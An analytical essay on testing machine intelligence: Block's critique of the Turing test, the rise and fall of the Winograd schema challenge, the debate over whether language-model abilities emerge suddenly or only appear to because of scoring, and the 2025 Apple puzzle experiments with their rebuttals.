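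A defender of the test could add the condition that the machine must reply sensibly without a store or search that grows unmanageably large. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the older view, arguing that the machine's verbal behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. That defence has to find a fault in replies that Block has stipulated are sensible.

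Block's argument counts against defining intelligence as passing the test, but much less against using the test as evidence of intelligence. Because the table could not exist, a real machine that talked sensibly for an hour about whatever an expert raised would have to be working out at least some of its replies. Short conversations provide weaker evidence because stored replies can cover more of them. Block suspected that a modest store of replies combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

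His argument also leaves room for degrees, although it addresses a yes-or-no question. He writes that a performance is misleading "to the degree that" it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human conversation, but it cannot have stored a reply to everything, so the useful question is how much of a given answer it has worked out. Researchers can investigate this by asking it questions whose answers it is unlikely to have seen.

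### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that would be easier to score than Turing's and harder to fake. It consists of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The machine has to say what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque named these pairs of sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in his 1972 thesis.

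The pairs rule out many shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other. The same is true of a program that relies on any other cue that doesn't depend on the word that changes, so such programs will average 50% if the testers choose one sentence from each pair at random.

Levesque's rules also excluded pairs in which the changed word itself gives the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so fast is also too easy, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together. Without these clues, it seemed that a machine would have to know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small, and apply that knowledge to the sentence.

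*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the test by researchers with a stake on both sides. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas and helped design the challenge with Levesque and co-author Leora Morgenstern. Vid Kocijan built one of the systems that defeated it.

The only competition took place at an AI conference in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems, mostly of a kind related to Winograd schemas but easier to collect, and the best got 58% right. In 2018 a rule-based system reached 57.1% on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, the first result better than chance on the whole set. Kocijan's group reached 72.5% in May 2019 by giving a language model extra training on pronoun problems, and by November another group had reached 90.1%. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no such training.

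Whether 90.1% is human level depends on which human score it is compared with. The designers had expected people to get nearly everything right. In one study people scored 92.1% on 143 of the sentences. A footnote in another study gives 86.5% for all 273 but doesn't describe the method.

The group that reached 90.1% had also built a harder successor, WinoGrande. They paid people online to write about 44,000 sentences, then trained many simple classifiers on samples of the sentences. They discarded the problems that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, because those problems probably contained a statistical clue. The group's model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande, against 94% for people, but by 2021 another model had reached about 91%.

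WinoGrande also had faults. Kocijan and colleagues found that its filter had often removed only one sentence of a pair, leaving more than half of the remaining sentences without the partner that protected them against shortcuts. Other sentences contained their own answer. In one about square tablecloths, the solver had to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

### An evasion or a finding?

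Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the Winograd challenge was easy for people and easy to score, but was not an adequate test of common-sense reasoning. This could look like moving the goalposts, because they had promoted the challenge and said that a program scoring well above 50% would have achieved something significant in understanding. When programs scored 90%, they decided that this was not very significant.

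But others had made the same objection before any machine could do the task. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding. Another researcher predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system. In 2013 several people suggested asking machines to explain their answers. The designers did not require explanations because they saw no clear way to grade them.

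Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked whether rising scores were real progress and found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, and people repair roofs far more often than trees. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that models often did much better on these 37 than on the rest. But they make up only 13.6% of the set, so they can't explain a score of 90% by themselves.

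Trichelair's group also altered sentences. In "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful", the answer is Paul. Swapping the names should change the answer to George, and a system that understands the sentence should get both versions right. The swap makes sense in 131 of the sentences. It doesn't work in the one about a trophy and a suitcase, for example, because a suitcase doesn't go inside a trophy. Kocijan and colleagues note that the rule-based system of 2018 did just as well after the swap, while the neural networks that outscored it did worse than before. This raises the suspicion that the networks guessed from the wording, as it would for a person who got the first version right and the second wrong.

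They also cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, who blamed the high scores on lenient scoring, leftover clues and overlap with the training text. When Elazar's team corrected for these, the models' performance dropped significantly. In separate experiments, systems that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for that choice.

The conclusion about the test counts as a finding because the altered sentences show that the 2019 systems partly relied on clues the test was supposed to exclude. The same objection would apply to anyone who relied on those clues. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), by other researchers, likewise says that machines could exploit weaknesses in the challenge without having the intelligence it was meant to require.

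Kocijan and colleagues also claim that machines had made little progress in common-sense reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. A faulty test cannot show whether a system has an ability. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that Elazar's analysis covers only systems with extra training on labelled examples, which excludes GPT-3's score of 88.3%. Their other evidence is a list of mistakes by the chatbots, translation programs and robots of the time, and many of those systems are now obsolete. A drop in performance is also not the same as a drop to chance, so the same results would fit a system that had some common sense and supplemented it with shortcuts.

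As a better test, they suggest having a machine read a long document and answer questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Most people can do both, so this test would not exclude ordinary humans. Language models now do both routinely, although not always reliably. Another suggested test is to question a machine interactively to find out how deeply it understands, but this brings back the scoring problem that the schemas were meant to avoid.

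Turing had proposed something similar in 1950, in reply to the neurosurgeon Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing pointed out that examiners already use oral questioning to check whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined asking a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Very few of GPT-4.5's interrogators asked it questions like these.

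## Whether language models gain abilities suddenly or gradually

The best score on the Winograd sentences rose from little better than chance to about 90% in less than two years. Language models might have suddenly gained an ability they had lacked, or they might have been improving steadily for years in a way that the scores did not show until late. If every model below a certain size lacks an ability and every model above it has it, there is a case for calling the ability binary. An ability that grows a little with each increase in model size is more a matter of degree.

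### The 2022 claim

Researchers usually measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. As models grow, their average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, so developers can forecast a large model's error from the errors of small ones.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which such forecasts fail. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, on a set of problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, until the model with 13 billion parameters scored well above chance. Google's LaMDA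 models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters.

On three-digit addition alone, the steep rise came at a larger model size. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite scores of 1% for the GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. OpenAI made no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so the steepest part of the curve is interpolated across a thirteenfold difference in size.

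Step-by-step reasoning also looked emergent. Prompting a model to write a chain of thought worked better than ordinary prompting on math word problems only once models reached about 100 billion parameters.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer takes $L$ steps, the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The probability of getting two steps right is then $p \times p$, and the probability of getting all of them right is

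$$A = p^L$$

If the scorer gives a point only for a perfect answer, $A$ is the model's expected score. If the scorer counts mistakes instead, the average count is $L(1-p)$. The table compares the two scores for a ten-step answer.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of mistakes | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
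| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If an answer takes $L = 10$ steps, each correct with independent probability $p$, the chance of a perfect answer is $p^L$. Raising $p$ from 0.80 to 0.99, an increase of about a quarter, raises that chance about eightfold. The slope of $p^L$ is $Lp^{L-1}$, so one more percentage point of accuracy per step adds about 1.3 points to the chance of a perfect answer when $p$ is 0.80 and about 9 points when $p$ is 0.99.

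Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size through the scaling law. A model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token, so $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$. Suppose the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, so that it equals $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ for a constant $c$ and a negative $\alpha$. Then the chance of getting $L$ tokens right is

$$A(N) = e^{-L(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

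Under this law, the loss halves each time the model grows by a certain factor. If the loss starts at 0.8 and the answer has ten tokens, successive halvings raise the score from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Someone who sees only the scores may think the ability appeared at the third or fourth model, although the loss fell by half each time.

A rough calculation shows how this could work for the three-digit sums. If every answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that it got 22%, 43% and 93% of single digits right. Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling in size up to 13 billion parameters, and by about 19 points per doubling after that. The implied accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so progress did not speed up on this measure.

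Multiple-choice questions produce jumps in a different way. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a model that raises that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no credit to full credit. Its Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24. An average over many questions jumps only if the correct option becomes the most probable one on many of them at about the same model size.

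### Testing the reply

Schaeffer and colleagues gave four GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, then scored the same outputs in two ways. When they required a perfect match, performance on the longer answers seemed to jump. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly. Under perfect matching, an answer of 8,154 when the sum is 8,164 gets the same zero as an answer of 12.

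They also enlarged the test. A hundred questions are too few to detect a success rate of one in a thousand, so a weak model can appear to have no ability. With more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They then found that over 92% of the abilities people had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact matching and multiple choice. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those two rules. They got stronger evidence by rescoring tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump under multiple-choice scoring. The jump disappeared under the Brier score.

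Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as network size increased. But when they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks.

This shows that a scoring rule can make an ability appear emergent, but not that it always does. The paper explicitly leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

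Wei and colleagues had already raised the issue of scoring in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved among small models even while their scores stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because nobody could use it to predict the model size at which scores would rise. The objection to all-or-nothing scoring is therefore not ad hoc, and it applies equally to marking a pupil's long division wrong because of one slip.

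The right way to score a model depends on the purpose. Counting partial successes is better for forecasting the next model's results. In tasks such as accounting, where a total with one wrong digit is useless, only fully correct answers should count.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's steps are not independent. A mistake in carrying can also spoil the next digit, so errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case where all ten steps succeed or fail together, a model with $p = 0.80$ gives a perfect answer 80% of the time, rather than the 11% expected if the steps were independent, and the jump disappears. A reasoning model may also notice and correct a mistake, so that one bad step no longer ruins the answer.

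The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose a model gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time but the tenth only 10% of the time. It will answer perfectly about 9% of the time, and almost all improvement must come from the tenth step. If the model learns that step suddenly, its score will jump because an ability really did appear suddenly.

The derivation assumes that $p$ changes smoothly, so it can't prove that $p$ does. It shows that a jump in the score is weak evidence of a jump in the ability, so researchers have to measure the separate steps.

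### The success rate someone demands

The required success rate also affects how capable a model appears. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. METR measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. On its original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Two people who read these results correctly could therefore differ more than tenfold on how long a task the model can handle, if one accepts failure half the time and the other only one time in five.

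These two figures can be used to test the assumption that steps fail independently. If the model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The reported 80% horizon is only 27 minutes, so the model fails short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply, probably because some short tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. The same caution applies to the 2025 reports that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles.

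Later models have outrun this set of tasks, which no longer gives reliable horizons for the strongest of them.

### Sudden learning during training

The clearest examples of sudden learning come from watching one network as it trains. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. They used problems in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. On a division task with 97 numbers, a small network got nearly all its training problems right within about 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on problems it had not seen.

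All-or-nothing scoring of a long answer can't explain this, because each answer is a single symbol ($L = 1$). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats grokking as a phase transition during training, comparable to water freezing.

But a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network that showed grokking did addition in clock arithmetic. It represented numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometry. The network developed this method gradually while it was still getting new problems wrong. Its performance on those problems improved sharply only later, as it lost what it had memorized. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, likewise warns that changes in behaviour and changes inside the network need not happen together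 or be equally abrupt.

Grokking also concerns how long a network has trained, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. It occurs in small networks on artificial problems, so it doesn't show that a large model learned arithmetic or logic in the same way.

### Training the same model many times

Most studies of model size train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which fixes details such as the network's starting values. For one task, they trained networks of each size 200 times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

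At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. But a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump if the run at one size happened to fail and the run at the next size succeeded.

Suppose, for example, that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that a larger network raises the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%.

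To check that exact matching had not created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which can change smoothly. The two groups remained. The researchers conclude that each trained network has either learned the method or not, while the probability of learning it changes gradually with size. This result does not fully fit either side of the dispute, because the gap between networks remained under a continuous score, but the ability did not always appear at one fixed size.

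They did find that no network with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers well, and that successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so anyone who looked only at typical results would have overestimated it.

Another of their experiments taught networks to turn statements into questions. "The man who can swim will win" should become "Will the man who can swim win?", but a network that moves the first auxiliary verb will produce "Can the man who swim will win?" The practice questions fitted both the correct rule and this one, and the test showed which a network had learned. Networks with three layers averaged around 70%. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. These larger networks differ in which rule they use, even though the test scores them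 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Training a large language model from scratch many times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset part of an existing one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and trained it further from 80 different starting points. They then tested it on MMLU, which has four options per question. When test questions made up 10% of the training data, the runs of the half-billion-parameter version fell into two groups, one scoring almost nothing and the other at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The low-scoring runs had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split reflects learning the format more than reasoning.

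Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a network when an ability appears. They used Pythia models in five sizes, with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In an individual run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models and never occurred in some small ones.

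The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to focus on the previous token and on the token to copy. The researchers took the last saved version of the model that failed and gave it the attention patterns from the first version that succeeded. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the improvement.

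This is better evidence of a sudden gain than a benchmark curve, because the researchers measured a probability instead of scoring answers as pass or fail, and changed the model's behaviour by changing the suspected cause. But the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, and continuing a sequence is a much narrower ability than general reasoning. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together, again in small models.

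### A threshold at 1.6 billion parameters

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, claim that reasoning improves markedly in models above about 1.6 billion parameters. They tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on common-sense questions and short logical proofs.

The models come from only six families, and eight of the models are above the line. Two of the eight belong to Apple's OpenELM family, which Hsiao and Dutta say does not fit the pattern on the common-sense questions. The other six come from three families, and some are versions of the same model with different final training.

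The position of the line depends largely on two models. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, got 19.57% of the common-sense questions right, about what guessing among five options would give. Stable LM 2, with 1.64 billion, got 43.00%. It is less than 7% larger, but it came out five years later and was trained on a much broader collection of text, including computer code and mathematics, so size is the least likely explanation for the difference.

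The logic tests also put GPT-2 at a disadvantage, because its prompt included only three worked examples while the other models got eight. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so there was no room for more. In proof by contradiction, GPT-2 XL scored 0% and a version of Stable LM 2 scored 22%. Hsiao and Dutta count this as further evidence of a gap between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters. But one OpenELM model with 270 million parameters scored 11% on these proofs.

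For proof by cases, Hsiao and Dutta put the threshold lower, between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They again compare a GPT-2 model, which scored 0%, with a larger model from another family, which scored 53%. But in their results before extra training, an OpenELM model with 270 million parameters, far below the supposed threshold, scored 41%.

After practising on proofs from the same generator, two models with 135 million and 270 million parameters reached 42% and 46% in proof by contradiction, about twice the score of the 1.6-billion-parameter model that had not practised. Other small models did not improve, and some got worse. The results show that small models often struggle with longer proofs, but they don't identify a size at which reasoning begins. A better test would train models of many sizes on the same data in the same way, with several random seeds for each.

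Wei and colleagues had said from the start that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. With 62 billion parameters, Google's PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. GPT-3 also could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training was the cause. Scaling PaLM up to 540 billion parameters was later enough for it to do better than chance on the same task, without the redesign they had suggested.

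### What the shape of a curve leaves open

Krakauer and colleagues think both sides use the wrong test for emergence. In complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of the whole system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and volume without following each molecule. Such a property doesn't have to appear suddenly. Conversely, a computer program may fail every test until someone writes its last line and then pass them all, but this wouldn't count as emergence.

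By this standard, a language model has an emergent ability only if it has formed a compact internal structure that explains its success. One candidate is a network trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it a board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, because another study described the same network as using many rules of thumb.

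They also distinguish ability from intelligence, which they describe as solving many problems with a few ideas and little effort. A calculator has impressive abilities but can't adapt them to a new kind of problem. They see no proof yet that language models have this kind of intelligence. Their definition of emergence comes from physics and applies to any system, so they did not devise it to exclude language models. Their standard for intelligence is more debatable. They illustrate it with gifted mathematicians and great scientists, but many people pass school mathematics by learning a separate procedure for each type of question.

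A score can change smoothly and predictably over the model sizes that researchers have tested even if some of the abilities behind it appear suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to work out 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the input bits. The total loss fell in steps, when the network learned which inputs mattered for a particular output. The steps were visible because the network had only 16 of these discoveries to make. If a language model makes many thousands of them at different times, its average loss could look smooth even if each discovery is sudden.

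The same smooth curve could come from a model that is slowly getting better at guessing. For addition, researchers could tell the difference by testing sums such as 4,999 + 1, where one carry leads to another, and by checking whether altering the part of the network that seems to handle carrying changes the answer as they predict.

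## The 2025 puzzle experiments and what failure shows about reasoning

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models solve small versions of certain puzzles and fail completely on larger ones. People disagreed about whether the models lacked a general method or had one and made mistakes applying it. Similarly, a model can get a long sum wrong because it never learned to carry, or because it knows how to carry and makes one mistake in forty digits.

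In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, people did better in 2025 than in 2024, while models did worse. That could mean the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. Researchers can also make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules.

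### Four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest of $n$ disks, the solver first has to move the other $n-1$ out of the way, then move the largest, then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $M(n)$ is the smallest number of moves,

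$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the method stays the same.

In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and must swap sides by sliding forwards or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

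The models had to write out every move. A program then checked the moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

### The collapse

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary LLMs built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller relative of R1. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

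On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models pulled ahead. On the largest, both kinds scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven disks (127 moves) or eight (255 moves). In River Crossing, most failed with only three pairs, which take 11 moves.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Then they wrote less, though most had plenty of their token allowance left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its chain of thought and went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the correct solution late, after many wrong attempts, and on the hardest it never found one.

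The most surprising result was that the models still failed at about the same number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi even when the researchers put an algorithm for solving it in the prompt. Critics replied that the models already knew this famous algorithm, so seeing it again could not help. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no real improvement.

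That reply is weaker than it looks. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but the one for Checker Jumping amounts to trying each possible move and backing up after a dead end, so a model that follows it still has to search. The Hanoi result stands, and it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure accurately, whether or not they could have found the procedure themselves.

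### The paper and its reputation

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", though they acknowledged that their puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning is a matter of degree could accept that claim, because it concerns how far the models' reasoning extends. However, the paper's title calls thinking an illusion, and its conclusion raises the possibility of "fundamental barriers".

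Others went further. ITPro called the paper "a huge blow for the 'reasoning' crowd". In Communications of the ACM, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that the models do not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they trained on, which is a weaker claim than its title suggests. 9to5Mac's *Apple's LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* complained that the reactions made it sound as if the paper had toppled the entire LLM industry. Even Keller and Eisenmann, who defend the possibility of machine cognition, say the paper concludes that reasoning LLMs do not think.

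The study has no human baseline, as The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn't so smart after all, Apple study finds* points out. The article also reports Marcus's remark that most people cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks either. If he is right, failing at eight disks does not show that a machine does not reason, because people who do reason fail too. Marcus drew the more modest conclusion that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms, which is also true of people.

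### Too little room, and crossings with no solution

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen ran the tests for this reply and credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but that doesn't affect whether the objections are right.

One objection was that a long list of moves does not fit within the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, reached a similar limit and said it matched the reported failures. It does not match them, because the models were already failing at eight disks, which take only 255 moves.

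Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it was stopping to keep the answer short. This could account for some incomplete answers, and perhaps for the drop in written reasoning. But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Neither a length limit nor a choice to stop early explains an illegal move at that point. In a revised version of the paper, they also dropped all towers of more than 12 disks.

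Lawsen's other main objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had tested such crossings and counted every answer as a failure. They have since removed those crossings. Lawsen says the models lost marks for correctly recognizing that these puzzles were impossible, but a model's answer of "impossible" is weak evidence that it recognized this. When Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini without tools, it sometimes declared solvable crossings logically impossible too.

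Removing the impossible crossings leaves the failures at three pairs untouched. That puzzle has a solution, and the answer is short.

### How far small slips can explain the collapse

As with long sums, small error rates add up when one mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the other moves, it solves a puzzle with $n$ disks with probability $p^{2^n-1}$. The table shows the result for two values of $p$.

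| Disks | Moves | Perfect run at 99.9% per move | Perfect run at 99.3% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 17% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | about 0% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect run falls from 77% with eight disks to 2% with 12. Khan and colleagues similarly calculate that 99.99% accuracy would give a perfect run with 13 disks only 44% of the time. They argue that the Apple researchers should have compared their results with such a baseline.

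The comparison works quite well for DeepSeek R1, which solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and collapsed at nine. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would predict 17% at eight disks and 3% at nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. R1's collapse could therefore be an ordinary error rate applied to an answer twice as long.

Claude's results are harder to explain this way. It solved five disks almost perfectly. If that means 95% of the time, a constant error rate per move would predict about 66% at eight disks. But with eight or more disks, hardly any of the solutions Claude tried in its chains of thought were right. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the tower grew, perhaps because it lost track of the disks or tried to skip ahead.

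The position of the first error doesn't settle the matter either, although Shojaee and colleagues suggest it does, stressing that on ten disks it typically came about a tenth of the way through. A solver that errs once in a hundred moves will on average make its first error at about move 100, however long the puzzle is. If the error rate is constant, the first error should therefore come at about the same move on 12 disks as on ten. But Claude sometimes got past move 100 on ten disks and failed before move 50 on 12. With so few attempts, some of this difference may be chance.

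The researchers tried to rule out slips by setting R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose its most probable token. R1 then failed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky random choices probably did not cause the collapse. R1 could still have slipped, however, because a model's most probable token can be wrong.

Occasional slips cannot explain the failures on River Crossing. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve an 11-move puzzle 99% of the time. Its success rate would fall to 5% only if it got about one move in four wrong. Claude typically made its first invalid move around move 4.

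Lawsen argues that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. Someone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can easily work out each next move, whereas other puzzles require choosing among many possibilities. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move crossing has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move tower, and suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger crossings in training. The two explanations are compatible. A model that has learned the Hanoi method from its training text can solve the tower without searching, but must still search for a solution to the crossing if it has no method for that puzzle. If that is what happened, the models were much better at applying a familiar procedure than at working one out, which is a more serious criticism of their reasoning than the collapse on tall towers.

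### Letting the models write programs

Khan and colleagues object that the experiment did not let the models write and run code. They call the result an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could plan but lacked the tools to carry out their plans. Writing out thousands of moves by hand is a bad way to solve the Tower of Hanoi, and a programmer would not do it.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Their answers were nearly always correct and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they could work it out themselves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

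The experiment by Khan's group is more informative. They let o4-mini and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, run Python code. Both solved River Crossing with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched through the possible crossings. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, such a search would take too long. GPT-4o devised a shortcut that did not work, ran it and gave an invalid answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model simulated it, detected the failure, switched to a different strategy and checked that before answering.

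Shojaee and colleagues reply with the example of a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands. This is a good reason to ban a program that contains the solution, but a less convincing reason to dismiss what o4-mini did, because no tool prompted it to test its plan or supplied its next strategy. Noticing that a plan fails and replacing it is a large part of reasoning, even if a computer does the bookkeeping. However, Khan's group describe only one comparison on one puzzle, which shows that o4-mini can do this but not how often it does.

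The tests with and without tools measure different abilities. A person who can explain the Hanoi method but loses count at move 40 understands the puzzle and is unreliable at carrying out the solution. If a bank needs somebody to follow a 255-step procedure, that unreliability matters more than the understanding.

### Newer models

The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 or before, and its scores are weak evidence of what later models can do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that the failures came from a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He cited no test, and he works for the company that makes these models, so his claim needs checking on the same puzzles. He also said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

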